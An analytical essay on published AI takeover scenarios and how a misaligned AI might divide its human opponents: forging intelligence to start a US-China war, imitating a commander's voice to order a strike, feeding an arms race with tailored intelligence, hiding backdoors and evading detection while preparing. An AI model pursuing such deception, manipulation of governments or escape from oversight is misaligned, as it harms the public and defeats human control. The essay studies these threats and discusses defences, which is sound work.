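# How misaligned AI divides its human opponents in published takeover scenarios

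## Takeover scenarios and why a divided opposition matters

In an AI takeover, AI systems decide what happens on Earth instead of people, and people who want to stop them cannot. A takeover scenario is a published, step-by-step story of how this could happen. The AI in such a story is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept. In several well-known scenarios, the AI benefits from quarrels between states, companies or factions, some of which it starts itself, and it never fights all of humanity at once.

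Some people close to AI development now see takeover as a near-term danger. Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He called the odds "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. The same month, he told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk over the coming year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

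These figures express one expert's confidence. There is no record of past takeovers to calculate a frequency from, as the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) points out about all such estimates in *We're all going to die?* In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) thinks a rogue AI is unlikely to overthrow governments by military force. He expects policymakers and national security professionals to dismiss dramatic takeover scenarios, and thinks AI safety advocates could more easily interest them in nearer risks, such as poorly controlled AI in military settings.

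### The main texts

Most of the argument about division comes from four texts. The oldest is *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview in which the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asks the researcher Carl Shulman how misaligned AIs could take power. Shulman describes a set of routes and bargaining moves rather than a single scenario with dates.

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, an early 2025 short story by AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, follows one AI, built by a fictional company, from its training to its victory.

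*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month scenario with two endings, "race" and "slowdown". The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, produced it. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record.

The same organisation published Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (the Compete for Control scenario) on January 11, 2026. It reruns *AI 2027* with two main changes. The leading American company has two domestic rivals only a month behind it, and the misaligned AI resists when people decide to shut it down.

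The four texts are less independent than they look. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo, Larsen and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for conversations that inspired his story. Veld thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for helping to shape the Compete for Control scenario, and Greenblatt for feedback on it. Three of the texts thus come from one circle of people who talk to each other, so their agreement that an AI would exploit human quarrels is weaker evidence than separate judgements would be.

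### What the writers claim for them

In the interview, Patel asks Shulman why anyone should write a takeover story when they could simply argue that a much smarter opponent wins. A strong chess program will beat you, but you cannot say in advance which moves it will use, because if you could, you would play as well as the program. Shulman accepts that nobody can name the particular software flaw or pathogen an AI would use, but he holds that if an outcome is likely, it should not be very hard to produce coherent rough outlines of how it comes about. He compares this to drawing samples from a distribution. One can also assume that the AI bargains at least as well as an effective human politician, and ask how much leverage that alone would give it.

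Clymer had a more personal reason. Partway through his story, he writes that it had seemed obvious that a vastly superior AI would win, but that this did not satisfy him because he wanted to see the steps. He warns that his guesses about them are "probably wildly off".

The writers differ in how much they claim. Clymer says of his story, "It's not a prediction", and he does not expect progress to be as fast or as hard to control as he portrays it. He calls it his worst nightmare, one of the most devastating futures he still finds plausible, and he hopes that foresight will prevent it.

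Kokotajlo and colleagues name "predictive accuracy" as their goal. They say that they were not steering towards any particular ending and want readers to be able to check years later who was right. They also say that their scenario is one of many possible futures, and they compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They are less confident about the period after that, which includes the takeover, because AI is then speeding up AI research. They think events in that period could plausibly run about five times slower or faster than in the scenario. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level general AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

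Veld's claim is less clear. An author's note describes the events as Veld's own view of what is most likely to happen, while Kokotajlo and Lifland "broadly agree that the events are at least plausible". Yet Veld found it hard to say which of two endings was more likely, and chose one largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo, commenting on the finished text, found the pattern of events a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. He still takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs in an imagined crisis. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The exercises are a good way to find moves that a lone writer would miss, but they test how the players behave, and a cabinet with real missiles might behave differently.

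A detailed scenario is nearly always improbable as a whole, even if each step looks sensible. If a scenario has 20 steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that they all happen is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The general claim behind the scenario could still be true, since many other stories could reach the same end. But vivid detail should not raise anyone's estimate of the danger. The detail is there so that readers can point to any step they think would fail.

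Governments also use scenarios, but design them differently. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, the British government's science office, GO-Science, combined six major uncertainties about AI into five contrasting futures. It left out any action by the British government so that officials could test policies against each future. In October 2025, Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo argued for a similar use in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. They wrote that anyone proposing a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes things better, because many proposals run into trouble at that point.

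The writers' policy views also matter when reading these scenarios. *AI 2027* stated that it was not a recommendation. By July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, the same group was calling for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to be delayed until 2040. These views don't make the scenarios wrong, but they are a reason to read the scenarios as arguments in story form, written by people who think the danger is real and want others to see it, rather than as evidence that the events would happen.

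### Why a joint response is the obstacle

An early misaligned AI is physically vulnerable because it runs on chips that people own, supply with electricity, and can switch off. Shulman says that even if an AI has secretly taken over the computers its overseers use to monitor it, the servers "could still be physically destroyed". Giant server farms are limited in number and easy to identify. The AI remains vulnerable until it either has infrastructure that works without people or controls human society.

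An AI could escape by copying its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, to a distant machine. The copy would still need chips to run, and most large collections of chips belong to governments and big companies. In Veld, the misaligned AI keeps this kind of escape as a last resort because it would be left with little computing power and no powerful allies.

Such an AI therefore has to avoid, outlast or break a joint human response. To avoid one, it must stay undetected. In Shulman's version this can go on for a long time, and overseers receive cheerful reports while the AI prepares. To outlast a response, an AI would need enough hidden machines, factories or weapons that a shutdown fails or looks too harmful to try. Shulman describes facilities that could rebuild an industrial base after a war, but calls the technology they need an extreme demand. Breaking the response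 requires that the people who could stop the AI do not act together.

A joint response may be easy to prevent because it demands so much. Governments and companies have to notice the danger, agree that the AI is its cause, and then shut down or isolate every large cluster of chips on which the AI could run, at about the same time. One powerful holdout can be enough to defeat this effort, since a state that keeps the model running gives the AI both chips and military protection. A state could hold out just because it trusts the AI slightly more than its rival, or believes the rival will secretly keep its own copy, even if it doesn't side with the AI.

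Christiano made a version of this argument in Toronto, saying that an AI working against a company or a government could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals" (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In his example, a government tries to shut AI down by drastic measures, and an ordinary person watching would not know whether the trouble came from the AI itself or from a government or technology companies abusing AI. Such confusion would hinder the response early, when people must agree on what they are facing.

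The fictional AIs reason in the same way. The AI in Clymer's scenario expects to win against a world that fights back, but prefers to weaken its opponents first. The AIs in Veld's Compete for Control scenario put their chance of takeover at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. Veld chose the 10% figure for the story, so it reflects how much weight Veld puts on human unity rather than a measured probability.

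Divide-and-rule means keeping opponents divided, or turning them against one another, so that they do not unite against you. Direct force means taking over by overpowering all opponents, even if they are united. The bar for takeover is the least capability and resources with which an attempt would probably succeed. The scenarios rest on the claim that divide-and-rule lowers this bar.

A simplified calculation shows how division among its opponents could help an AI. Let strength be a single number, and give two great powers 10 each. An AI that uses direct force against both at once needs more than 20. If it can face them one at a time and recover in between, it needs a little over 10. If the powers have first spent half their strength fighting each other, it needs only a little over 5 to do the same. Real power does not add up so neatly, and two states on a war footing may be more alert and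 better armed than two at peace. In this calculation, division matters only in a middle range, because an AI with a strength of 100 could defeat both powers together and an AI with a strength of 1 could not defeat either, even after they had fought each other. The dispute is about how wide that range is and whether real AI systems would spend long in it.

### Who causes the quarrel

"The AI divides its opponents" can describe three different situations, and the scenarios move between them, not always explicitly. In the first, the AI creates a reason for conflict that would not otherwise exist, as when Clymer's AI feeds false intelligence to two governments. In the second, the AI widens an existing conflict. The offers of help in the Compete for Control scenario do this, because the countries that receive them already fear that the United States will leave them behind. In the third, people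 are divided without any help from the AI, and the AI benefits.

In Shulman's account of robot armies, the AI does not cause the division among its human opponents. He says that the major powers obviously share an interest in AI not overthrowing every government. But if they distrust each other too much to agree on limits, each may build a large automated military to avoid falling behind, and an AI that has secretly corrupted the software ends up controlling all of these militaries. Christiano has a similar worry about competition. According to Gibbs, he thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that the United States concludes that further development is unsafe after the technology has already reached an adversary. Washington would then have to choose between continuing development it considers dangerous and stopping while the other side continues.

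One way to tell whether the AI created a conflict or exploited an existing one is to ask whether the conflict would remain without the AI's efforts to stir up trouble. Sometimes both are partly true. In Clymer's story, the AI creates a war, but its forged warnings work partly because the governments are already rivals and half expect the worst of each other.

The distinction matters because each case needs different evidence. To create a war, an AI must make two governments believe falsehoods that both have every reason to check, which probably takes the most skill. Widening an existing quarrel takes less, since the audience is already inclined to listen. Division that arises without the AI's help requires no persuasion, and there is a great deal of evidence for it because states and companies already compete. A long history of rivalry between great powers makes it likely that they would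 respond badly to a misaligned AI, but it is very little evidence that an AI could talk two cautious governments into a war.

The remedies also differ. Secure communications and a direct line between rival capitals would help against forged intelligence, but they would do much less when two governments understand each other and each still refuses to stop first.

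## False intelligence that starts a war between the United States and China

Joshua Clymer's story has the fullest example of an AI starting a war. In the part titled "Missiles and Lies", the misaligned AI, U3, deceives the American and Chinese governments until they attack each other. In an interview in *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Clymer put the chance of a takeover at "maybe 40%". He said that if AI advanced very fast and a takeover followed, it would go roughly as in the story.

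### The plot

By this stage U3 has secretly taken over the computers of OpenEye, the fictional American company that built it. Copies also run in Chinese, Russian and Israeli data centres, because U3 let foreign spies steal it. U3 is preparing a biological attack that would kill most people, and it expects to win the fight that follows. But nuclear submarines and some pilots would survive and could bomb U3's new factories before it had built many. So U3 looks for a way to make the strongest countries use up their weapons on each other first.

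An office assistant in Zhongnanhai, the compound in Beijing where China's leaders work, receives a message saying that a senior party member needs a memo for an invasion of Taiwan in three months and that it should be left in office 220. The assistant hurries to write it, and later that day a CIA informant takes it from the office. Over several weeks, U3 plants more false clues through government messaging apps it has broken into and Chinese aides it is blackmailing, until the CIA is confident that China will invade.

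Meanwhile U3 convinces Beijing that the United States is planning a pre-emptive strike on China's AI supply chains. China's leaders are surprised, but they can see that American forces in the Pacific have grown and that American munitions production has risen over the past month. Clymer does not explain this buildup, but presumably Washington is preparing for the invasion it now expects. If so, U3's lie to Washington has produced evidence that makes Beijing more likely to believe it too. Although Clymer does not describe it, the effect would probably work in the other direction as well, since Chinese preparations for an American strike could look to Washington like preparations for an invasion.

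U3 then breaks into a military communication channel and calls an American warship off Taiwan, imitating the voice of a 50-year-old commander. It tells the officer who answers that Chinese landing craft are heading for Taiwan, and orders a strike on a Chinese ground base before the base can strike the ship. The officer checks the authentication codes from the call against his own, finds that they match, and approves the strike.

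The president is as surprised as anyone, and cannot tell whether this is a disaster or a stroke of luck. He is unwilling to admit a mistake to voters, and privately tells members of Congress that the invasion would probably have led to war anyway and that this is an opportunity to set China back. Congress authorises force despite confusion and suspicion about what happened. China destroys the ship, and American missiles hit Chinese data centres and military bases. China fires at Hawaii, Guam, Alaska and California, and some of its missiles get through.

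Clymer's dates contradict each other. He puts the strike on the Chinese base in July 2026, but he puts the outbreak of disease, which comes two weeks after the war begins, in June. The order of events is clear, but the dates are too inconsistent to support conclusions about timing.

### What U3 gains from the war

Within two weeks both countries have fired most of their conventional long-range missiles, and their navies and air bases are worn down. U3 had hoped for a full nuclear war but does not get one, because national security officials find the war's origins suspicious. When the pandemic starts, the two governments agree to an emergency treaty. They now share an enemy in the disease and "possibly whoever (or whatever) is behind it".

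The division therefore ends at about the moment when U3 attacks everyone. Later the United States and China both fight U3, and they even fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities after Russia surrenders to it. U3's lasting advantage comes from exhausting its opponents rather than keeping them apart. They have few long-range missiles left to fire at its bases, and many of the bases they hit are decoys. With the strengths used in the earlier calculation, the two powers together could now bring a strength of 10 against U3 instead of 20.

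Copies of U3 run in Chinese data centres, and American missiles destroy data centres in China. Clymer does not discuss this harm to U3.

The plot also carries a risk of discovery, which matters more to an AI that already expects to win. Suppose, for illustration, that U3 has a 90% chance of winning without the war and 97% with it, but only 30% if people trace the forgeries to it too early. If *e* is the chance of early discovery, the plot is worth trying only when 0.97(1 − *e*) + 0.30*e* is greater than 0.90, so *e* must be below about 10%. An AI with poor odds could accept a much higher risk. The plot therefore makes most sense for an AI that is very good at forgery but still weak in factories and weapons, which is roughly U3's position.

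### Access to secret channels

U3 needs access to both governments' communications, and Clymer describes a way into each. In China, U3 is already running in data centres. In the United States, OpenEye's defence arm works with about thirty small teams in government agencies and contractors, and U3 has hidden malware in OpenEye's code that infects each new machine where engineers install the code. Clymer doesn't explain how U3 gets into the warship's channel; he writes only that human hackers occasionally managed such a break-in and that it was easy enough for U3.

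Real spies also go after secure messages, often by attacking the user instead of the encryption. In June 2026, *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported an FBI warning that Russian intelligence officers were trying to steal backup recovery keys from high-risk users of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A thief with such a key can access a user's backed-up messages without finding a flaw in the encryption.

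Military networks should be harder to enter, though people inside government are not sure how much harder. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that American agencies have spent billions of dollars on military uses of AI, including tests of whether hostile AI systems could break into military networks or crack nuclear codes. Little of that work anticipated models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking. This makes Clymer's assumption less strange than it was when he published the story in early 2025, though it is not evidence that an AI could speak on a warship's command channel unnoticed.

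A forger can sometimes plant false intelligence without a break-in if the enemy is already listening, and people tend to trust a secret more when they had to work to get it. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls making a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, on the night of January 5, 2025, knowing that Russian forces were listening. U3 uses the same trick in office 220, where it lets the CIA steal false intelligence.

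### Whether the forgeries would survive a check

The invasion described in the Taiwan memo is false, but the memo would be difficult to expose as a fake because a Chinese official prepared it in a Chinese government office, believing that a superior wanted it. If the CIA checked the paper, the author and the informant, it would find nothing wrong with any of them.

The best check would be to look for an invasion force. Invading Taiwan would take many ships and troops and a lot of fuel, and satellites would probably show whether China was gathering them. In the story, the CIA becomes confident through memos, messages and aides, all of which U3 can influence, and Clymer does not describe anyone checking for an invasion force. U3 might be able to alter satellite images too, but it would then have to control more systems without making a mistake. Alternatively, China might really begin to mobilise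 in response to the American build-up, which would provide the missing evidence without any forgery. U3 would therefore do best to start by deceiving the side that reacts most visibly.

A false report did send American forces into action against a Chinese target in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military and immediately caused alarm, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) explains that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

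American forces prepared to intercept and board a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo. Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation, Geo News reported in *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying.

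This was an error, not a forgery. It supports one part of Clymer's plot quite well, since a false claim about China spread through the American military and had forces preparing to act before anyone caught it. It supports the forgery itself much less. The chatbot had misread the evidence, so officials could find the mistake by going back to the cargo. U3 plants false evidence, so rechecking it would only repeat the lie, and officials would need a source that U3 had not touched.

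Biddle draws a different lesson from the ship, arguing that the technology industry is absorbed in imaginary doomsdays while a real one nearly happened under direct human supervision, with no malicious AI involved. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) likewise reports analysts' warnings that careless use of AI in defence could cause catastrophic miscalculation. Biddle and these analysts are right that a war could start this way without any AI trying to cause one, and that this is the better-documented danger. But a war started by carelessness and one started by a scheming AI would both depend on people acting on a machine's conclusion before checking it, so stronger checks would help against both.

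*The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) argues that corrupting data becomes a military strategy as analysis comes to depend on AI and large amounts of data. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports that warning from a Special Operations leader. Both sources are concerned with human enemies, but a misaligned AI could also corrupt data or deceive analysts, and it might already be running inside the systems that do the analysis.

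U3 lies to each government about the other's secret intentions. Neither government can inspect the other's intentions directly, so these lies are much harder to expose than some other forgeries. For example, *The Operational Threat of AI-Generated Disinformation* (Collins, 2026) describes fake videos of a strike on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln that circulated during the Iran war. The videos might mislead the public, but the US Navy can check whether its own carrier is on fire.

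### Whether an officer would obey a forged order

A familiar voice is no longer good evidence of who is calling. In mid-June 2025 someone opened a Signal account in the name of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, and used AI to imitate his voice. The impostor left voice and text messages for at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025). It was the latest of several cases of impostors posing as senior American officials. Goldman (2025), in *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease of AI*, took it as a sign of how easy voice scams had become.

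The State Department warned all its embassies and consulates in a cable dated July 3, Fortune (2025) reported. Officials wrote in the cable that the impostor probably wanted "access to information or accounts", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers* (2025). The case shows that somebody could fake the voice and reach ministers with it, and that the department found out within weeks. It is poor evidence that a forged order would work, because a voicemail on a private messaging app carries no military codes and the impostor was not asking anybody to open fire.

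Fraud against companies is a closer match, because it deceived employees who thought they were obeying their superiors. Kapko (2026), in *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*, reports that in November 2026 authorities accused three men of using AI to impersonate chief executives and lawyers and taking $129 million from businesses. The men allegedly persuaded accounting staff to send large wire transfers. If the accusation is true, an AI imitation of a boss can get a subordinate to do something damaging that is within the subordinate's job.

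Fraudsters can fail often and try another company, but U3 has to succeed the first time it calls the ship. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt works, and *d* the chance that someone notices a failed attempt and ends the scheme. A forger who keeps trying until one of these happens succeeds with probability *p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)). With *p* at 20% and *d* at 5%, that is about 83%. With *d* at 90%, it drops to about 22%. A planted memo has a low *d*, because an informant who misses it raises no alarm and U3 can plant another. An order to attack China has a high *d*, because rejecting it would set off an investigation. U3's quiet groundwork is therefore a far more believable part of the scenario than its phone call.

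U3 gets past this difficulty because it has the right codes. Clymer does not explain how it obtained them, though the scene depends on it. The officer's check works as designed, but it relies on the codes being secret. A second check has to use something else to stop an intruder who has both the codes and the channel. For example, the officer could call the commander back over a separate line. The FBI gives the public similar advice. After scammers used AI-generated videos of senior FBI officials to send people to fake crime-reporting websites, its Internet Crime Complaint Center pointed out that it has no social media presence, SC Media reported in *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online* (2026). Anyone who knows this can ignore the videos, however convincing they look.

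The crew could also test the forged order's claim that Chinese landing craft are crossing towards Taiwan, since the ship's own radar or other American vessels nearby might detect them if they were there. An officer about to attack the territory of a nuclear power has strong reasons to look, and to ask why the order came to one ship by voice. U3 would have to falsify the sensor readings as well, or rely on the officer being too rushed to check them. Weeks of warnings about an invasion would make him more likely to rush.

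### Whether leaders would go to war without asking

The president in Clymer's story never asks Beijing what is going on, though the two governments can clearly talk. They agree earlier not to deploy the most powerful AI systems widely, and they quickly negotiate a treaty after the war begins. The president also doesn't first find out who ordered the strike, though the commander whose voice U3 imitated could presumably have denied giving the order. This step in the plot depends less on U3's abilities, and more on human failings, than any other.

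Clymer's explanation is partly political, since the president does not want to admit a mistake. The forged memo also gives him less reason to apologise for an accidental first shot, because it leads him to expect a Chinese invasion within weeks anyway. Beijing already has intelligence that Washington plans a surprise attack when an American missile lands on a Chinese base. If the president did call to say that it was an accident, China's leaders might think that an attacker would say the same.

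It is encouraging that American officials found the mistake about the Chinese ship and called off the operation, but they did so before anyone had boarded, when stopping carried little risk. The president in the story would have to stop after an attack, in public, with a Chinese reply perhaps already on its way. A fairer comparison would be a government that learned it had fired on a nuclear power by mistake, and the ship case doesn't show how Washington would behave then.

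The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that building AI into nuclear command systems may give leaders false confidence in the information they use to understand events. It also recommends that nuclear-armed states examine the conventional weapons, sensors and intelligence systems that feed into their decisions. The officials in Clymer's scenario do become suspicious, and their doubts help keep the war from turning nuclear. By then most of the missiles are gone, so the forgeries had to be believed for only a few weeks to serve U3's main purpose.

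## Feeding an arms race from both sides

Clymer's U3 starts a war so that its opponents use up their weapons. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI instead wants the United States and China to build weapons as fast as they can, because it expects to control the weapons.

### The build-up in *AI 2027*

The AI, Agent-5, belongs to OpenBrain, the fictional American company that leads the field. Its predecessor, Agent-4, secretly designed it to serve Agent-4's interests rather than the company's. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far more capable than any person, and officials in Washington almost always do what it recommends. DeepCent, China's leading AI company, has a misaligned AI of its own.

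The two governments fear each other long before Agent-5 mentions Chinese weapons. In August 2027, American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent defenceless, and the White House asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres. American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%. Hawks in Beijing want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. These fears are partly justified, since the Americans are planning strikes and China has stolen the weights of an earlier OpenBrain model.

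In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and to prepare for a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons within a few months that could resist all of this. The generals put aside their unease about letting machines act without a person approving each decision, and they speed up Agent-5's entry into the armed forces and the arms industry. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

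Agent-5 is supplying tailored intelligence, meaning true or false information made to shape what one side believes about the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the claim is false at first, but if it is, it would soon become true. Once America starts building, the Chinese AIs can point to real American factories, and Agent-5 can point to China's reply. Agent-5's story therefore becomes easier to believe over time, whereas U3's story about an invasion of Taiwan becomes harder to believe with every month that no invasion comes.

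It might take very little exaggeration to keep an arms race going. Suppose each country wants 90% of the strength it thinks its rival has, and adjusts its forces once a round. If both know the truth, both forces shrink by 10% a round, and after ten rounds a force of 100 is down to about 35. If each country's adviser overstates the rival's strength by 20%, each country aims for 108% of what its rival really has, and after ten rounds both forces have grown to about 216. Governments don't buy weapons by formula. Still, an AI might well prefer exaggerating a real arsenal to inventing one, because an analyst who checked the claim would find the arsenal and could dispute only its size.

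To build quickly, both countries create special economic zones, where an AI acts as central planner and the usual red tape does not apply. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI work there for high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new capacity goes to consumer goods and some to weapons, but most goes to building more factories.

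By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, about the rate at which American factories make cars. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year without outside supplies, and faster with trade. If robot output doubled in a year, the zones would make about 17 million robots in the next twelve months.

One of their reasons for expecting such speed is that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is a weak comparison, because a car factory doesn't make car factories. A robot economy would also have to make its own machine tools, motors and chips, and mine the materials for them, and the slowest of these would limit how fast the economy could grow. A slower build-up would give people longer to notice that something was wrong, though it would not change who controlled the machines.

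### Why the AIs want weapons but no war

A war would destroy the factories and chips that the AIs need, while an arms race adds to them. As in the earlier calculation, suppose each power starts with a strength of 10 and adds 20 more in machines that AIs run. Both now look three times as strong, but if the machines stop obeying, people have a combined strength of 20 and the AIs have 40. The AIs reach 40 only if the American and Chinese AIs act together, which they do in the scenario because they have made a secret deal.

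Agent-5 also gains positions of trust. A footnote to the race ending of *AI 2027* lists ideas for the build-up, including undersea drones that follow enemy nuclear submarines and small attack drones that a few spies could smuggle in and launch at data centres. The other ideas give Agent-5 jobs in military intelligence, command and control, espionage and counterespionage. In those jobs, it would largely decide what American commanders know about China, and it would displace the people best placed to notice that it was exaggerating.

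The AIs have to keep both governments frightened enough to keep arming, but not enough to attack. This looks like the most fragile part of the plan. A government that expects a nuclear first strike has a reason to strike before its rival does, and the Pentagon already has a plan for attacking Chinese data centres. In the scenario's other ending, China considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterparts would have to keep this balance for about a year, including during accidents and crises they had not planned. Unlike any human diplomat, they have the advantage that AIs with a common interest in peace advise both sides.

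### The same build-up without a lie

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and replaces it with safer models. One of them, Safer-3, sets out the President's options honestly. He can hold back and let China overtake, race hard at the risk of a war that might turn nuclear, or make a deal. He chooses to race. DeepCent's AI, which is probably misaligned, gives Beijing similar arguments, and both countries announce special economic zones. OpenBrain expects robot production to reach a million a month by mid-2028, about half a year earlier than in the race ending.

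The arms race therefore doesn't depend on Agent-5's deception, at least on the American side. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote both endings, so comparing them shows their view of great-power rivalry but doesn't test it. They evidently think the two countries would build robot armies even if Washington had an honest adviser.

Shulman took this further in the 2023 interview with Patel. His AIs have already corrupted the software, so they only have to wait while governments that distrust each other order more robots. Shulman expects industry to grow so fast at this stage that a major power left out would be helpless against one that took part, so each has a strong reason to join. When the takeover comes, a largely automated military disobeys an order. Even a country without a robot army would be exposed, because AIs would run its factories.

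Patel objected that nobody would be naive enough to give one AI control over all the robots. Shulman replied that separate controls would not help if AIs had designed the systems to be vulnerable "from the bottom up". Patel then gave the example of Ken Thompson, a co-developer of the Unix operating system, who revealed around the time of his Turing Award that he had hidden a backdoor in it. The example supports Shulman in showing that a trusted designer can hide a flaw from a system's users. Hiding flaws in the weapons of several countries whose engineers are all looking for sabotage would be much harder.

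Agent-5 may stir up fear to shorten the build-up, even though lying carries a risk of being caught that silence avoids. Suppose a silent AI needs 24 months for the build-up and has a 2% chance of discovery each month. Its chance of staying hidden throughout is 0.98^24, or about 62%. If alarming reports halve the time but raise the monthly risk to 3%, the chance rises to 0.97^12, or about 69%. Silence is better if governments are already building as fast as they can, because lies would then add risk without saving time.

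Shulman also argues that each side is more likely to risk building dangerous robot armies when the race is close. A country that is a year or two ahead can put off building them because it still has "plenty of breathing room". This would make a narrow American lead more dangerous than a wide one.

### The rivalry in late 2026

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that observers see China as "slightly behind" the United States at the cutting edge of AI. It names Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Mythos as examples of the two countries' strongest models. The gap is similar to the one in *AI 2027*, where the fictional Chinese company is about six months behind in mid-2026.

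American officials also accuse China of closing the gap by taking American work. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, around the time of the May 2026 summit, a White House memo by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. On September 8, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lim and Kok report that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware, and that China called the accusation "groundless".

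Officials on both sides came to distrust each other on their own, as Shulman's version requires, and there is no sign that an AI planted this suspicion. An adviser like Agent-5 would also find a receptive audience, because another report of secret Chinese progress would fit what American agencies have already said in public.

The same two governments are talking, however. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue at the May summit. It was the first such dialogue under the Trump administration, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported beforehand. The first session took place in September as part of regular trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). After Xi visited the United States later that month, China's state news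 agency announced that the two countries would hold another round in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

These are modest steps. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the talks went ahead while Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a date for the next round. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

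U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions, a safeguard that both militaries abandon in *AI 2027*. China's public summary mentioned neither topic.

### Where the move could break

Inspection would work best before China started building. If Agent-5 falsely claimed that China was building robot factories, satellite images of empty land could disprove the claim, provided that people rather than Agent-5 examined them. Once China had begun to build, an inspection would confirm the threat. Inspectors could count the robots, but they could not easily find out whose orders the robots would follow. Limiting the number of robots would still help, because an AI would have fewer to take over.

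American officials in the scenario consider an arms control treaty in August 2027. They see that large data centres are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point, but they prefer to extend America's lead. In the slowdown ending, the talks fail even though both countries have worked on technical ways to enforce a deal. Neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither is convinced that the technology can prove that the other is honest.

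If American and Chinese officials talked directly and compared what their AIs were telling them, they could find both AIs making the same alarming case and asking for the same powers. Inspectors would miss this, and it ought to worry both governments. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that an incident channel would require the two countries only to admit that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials also argue that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and risks. People who learn about China this way depend less on an AI's account of it.

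An incident channel would probably not be enough, because Agent-5's plan produces no accident or cyberattack to report, only a series of worrying assessments. Officials would need to discuss those assessments, which governments usually keep secret from their rivals. Each side would also have to answer when the other called. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

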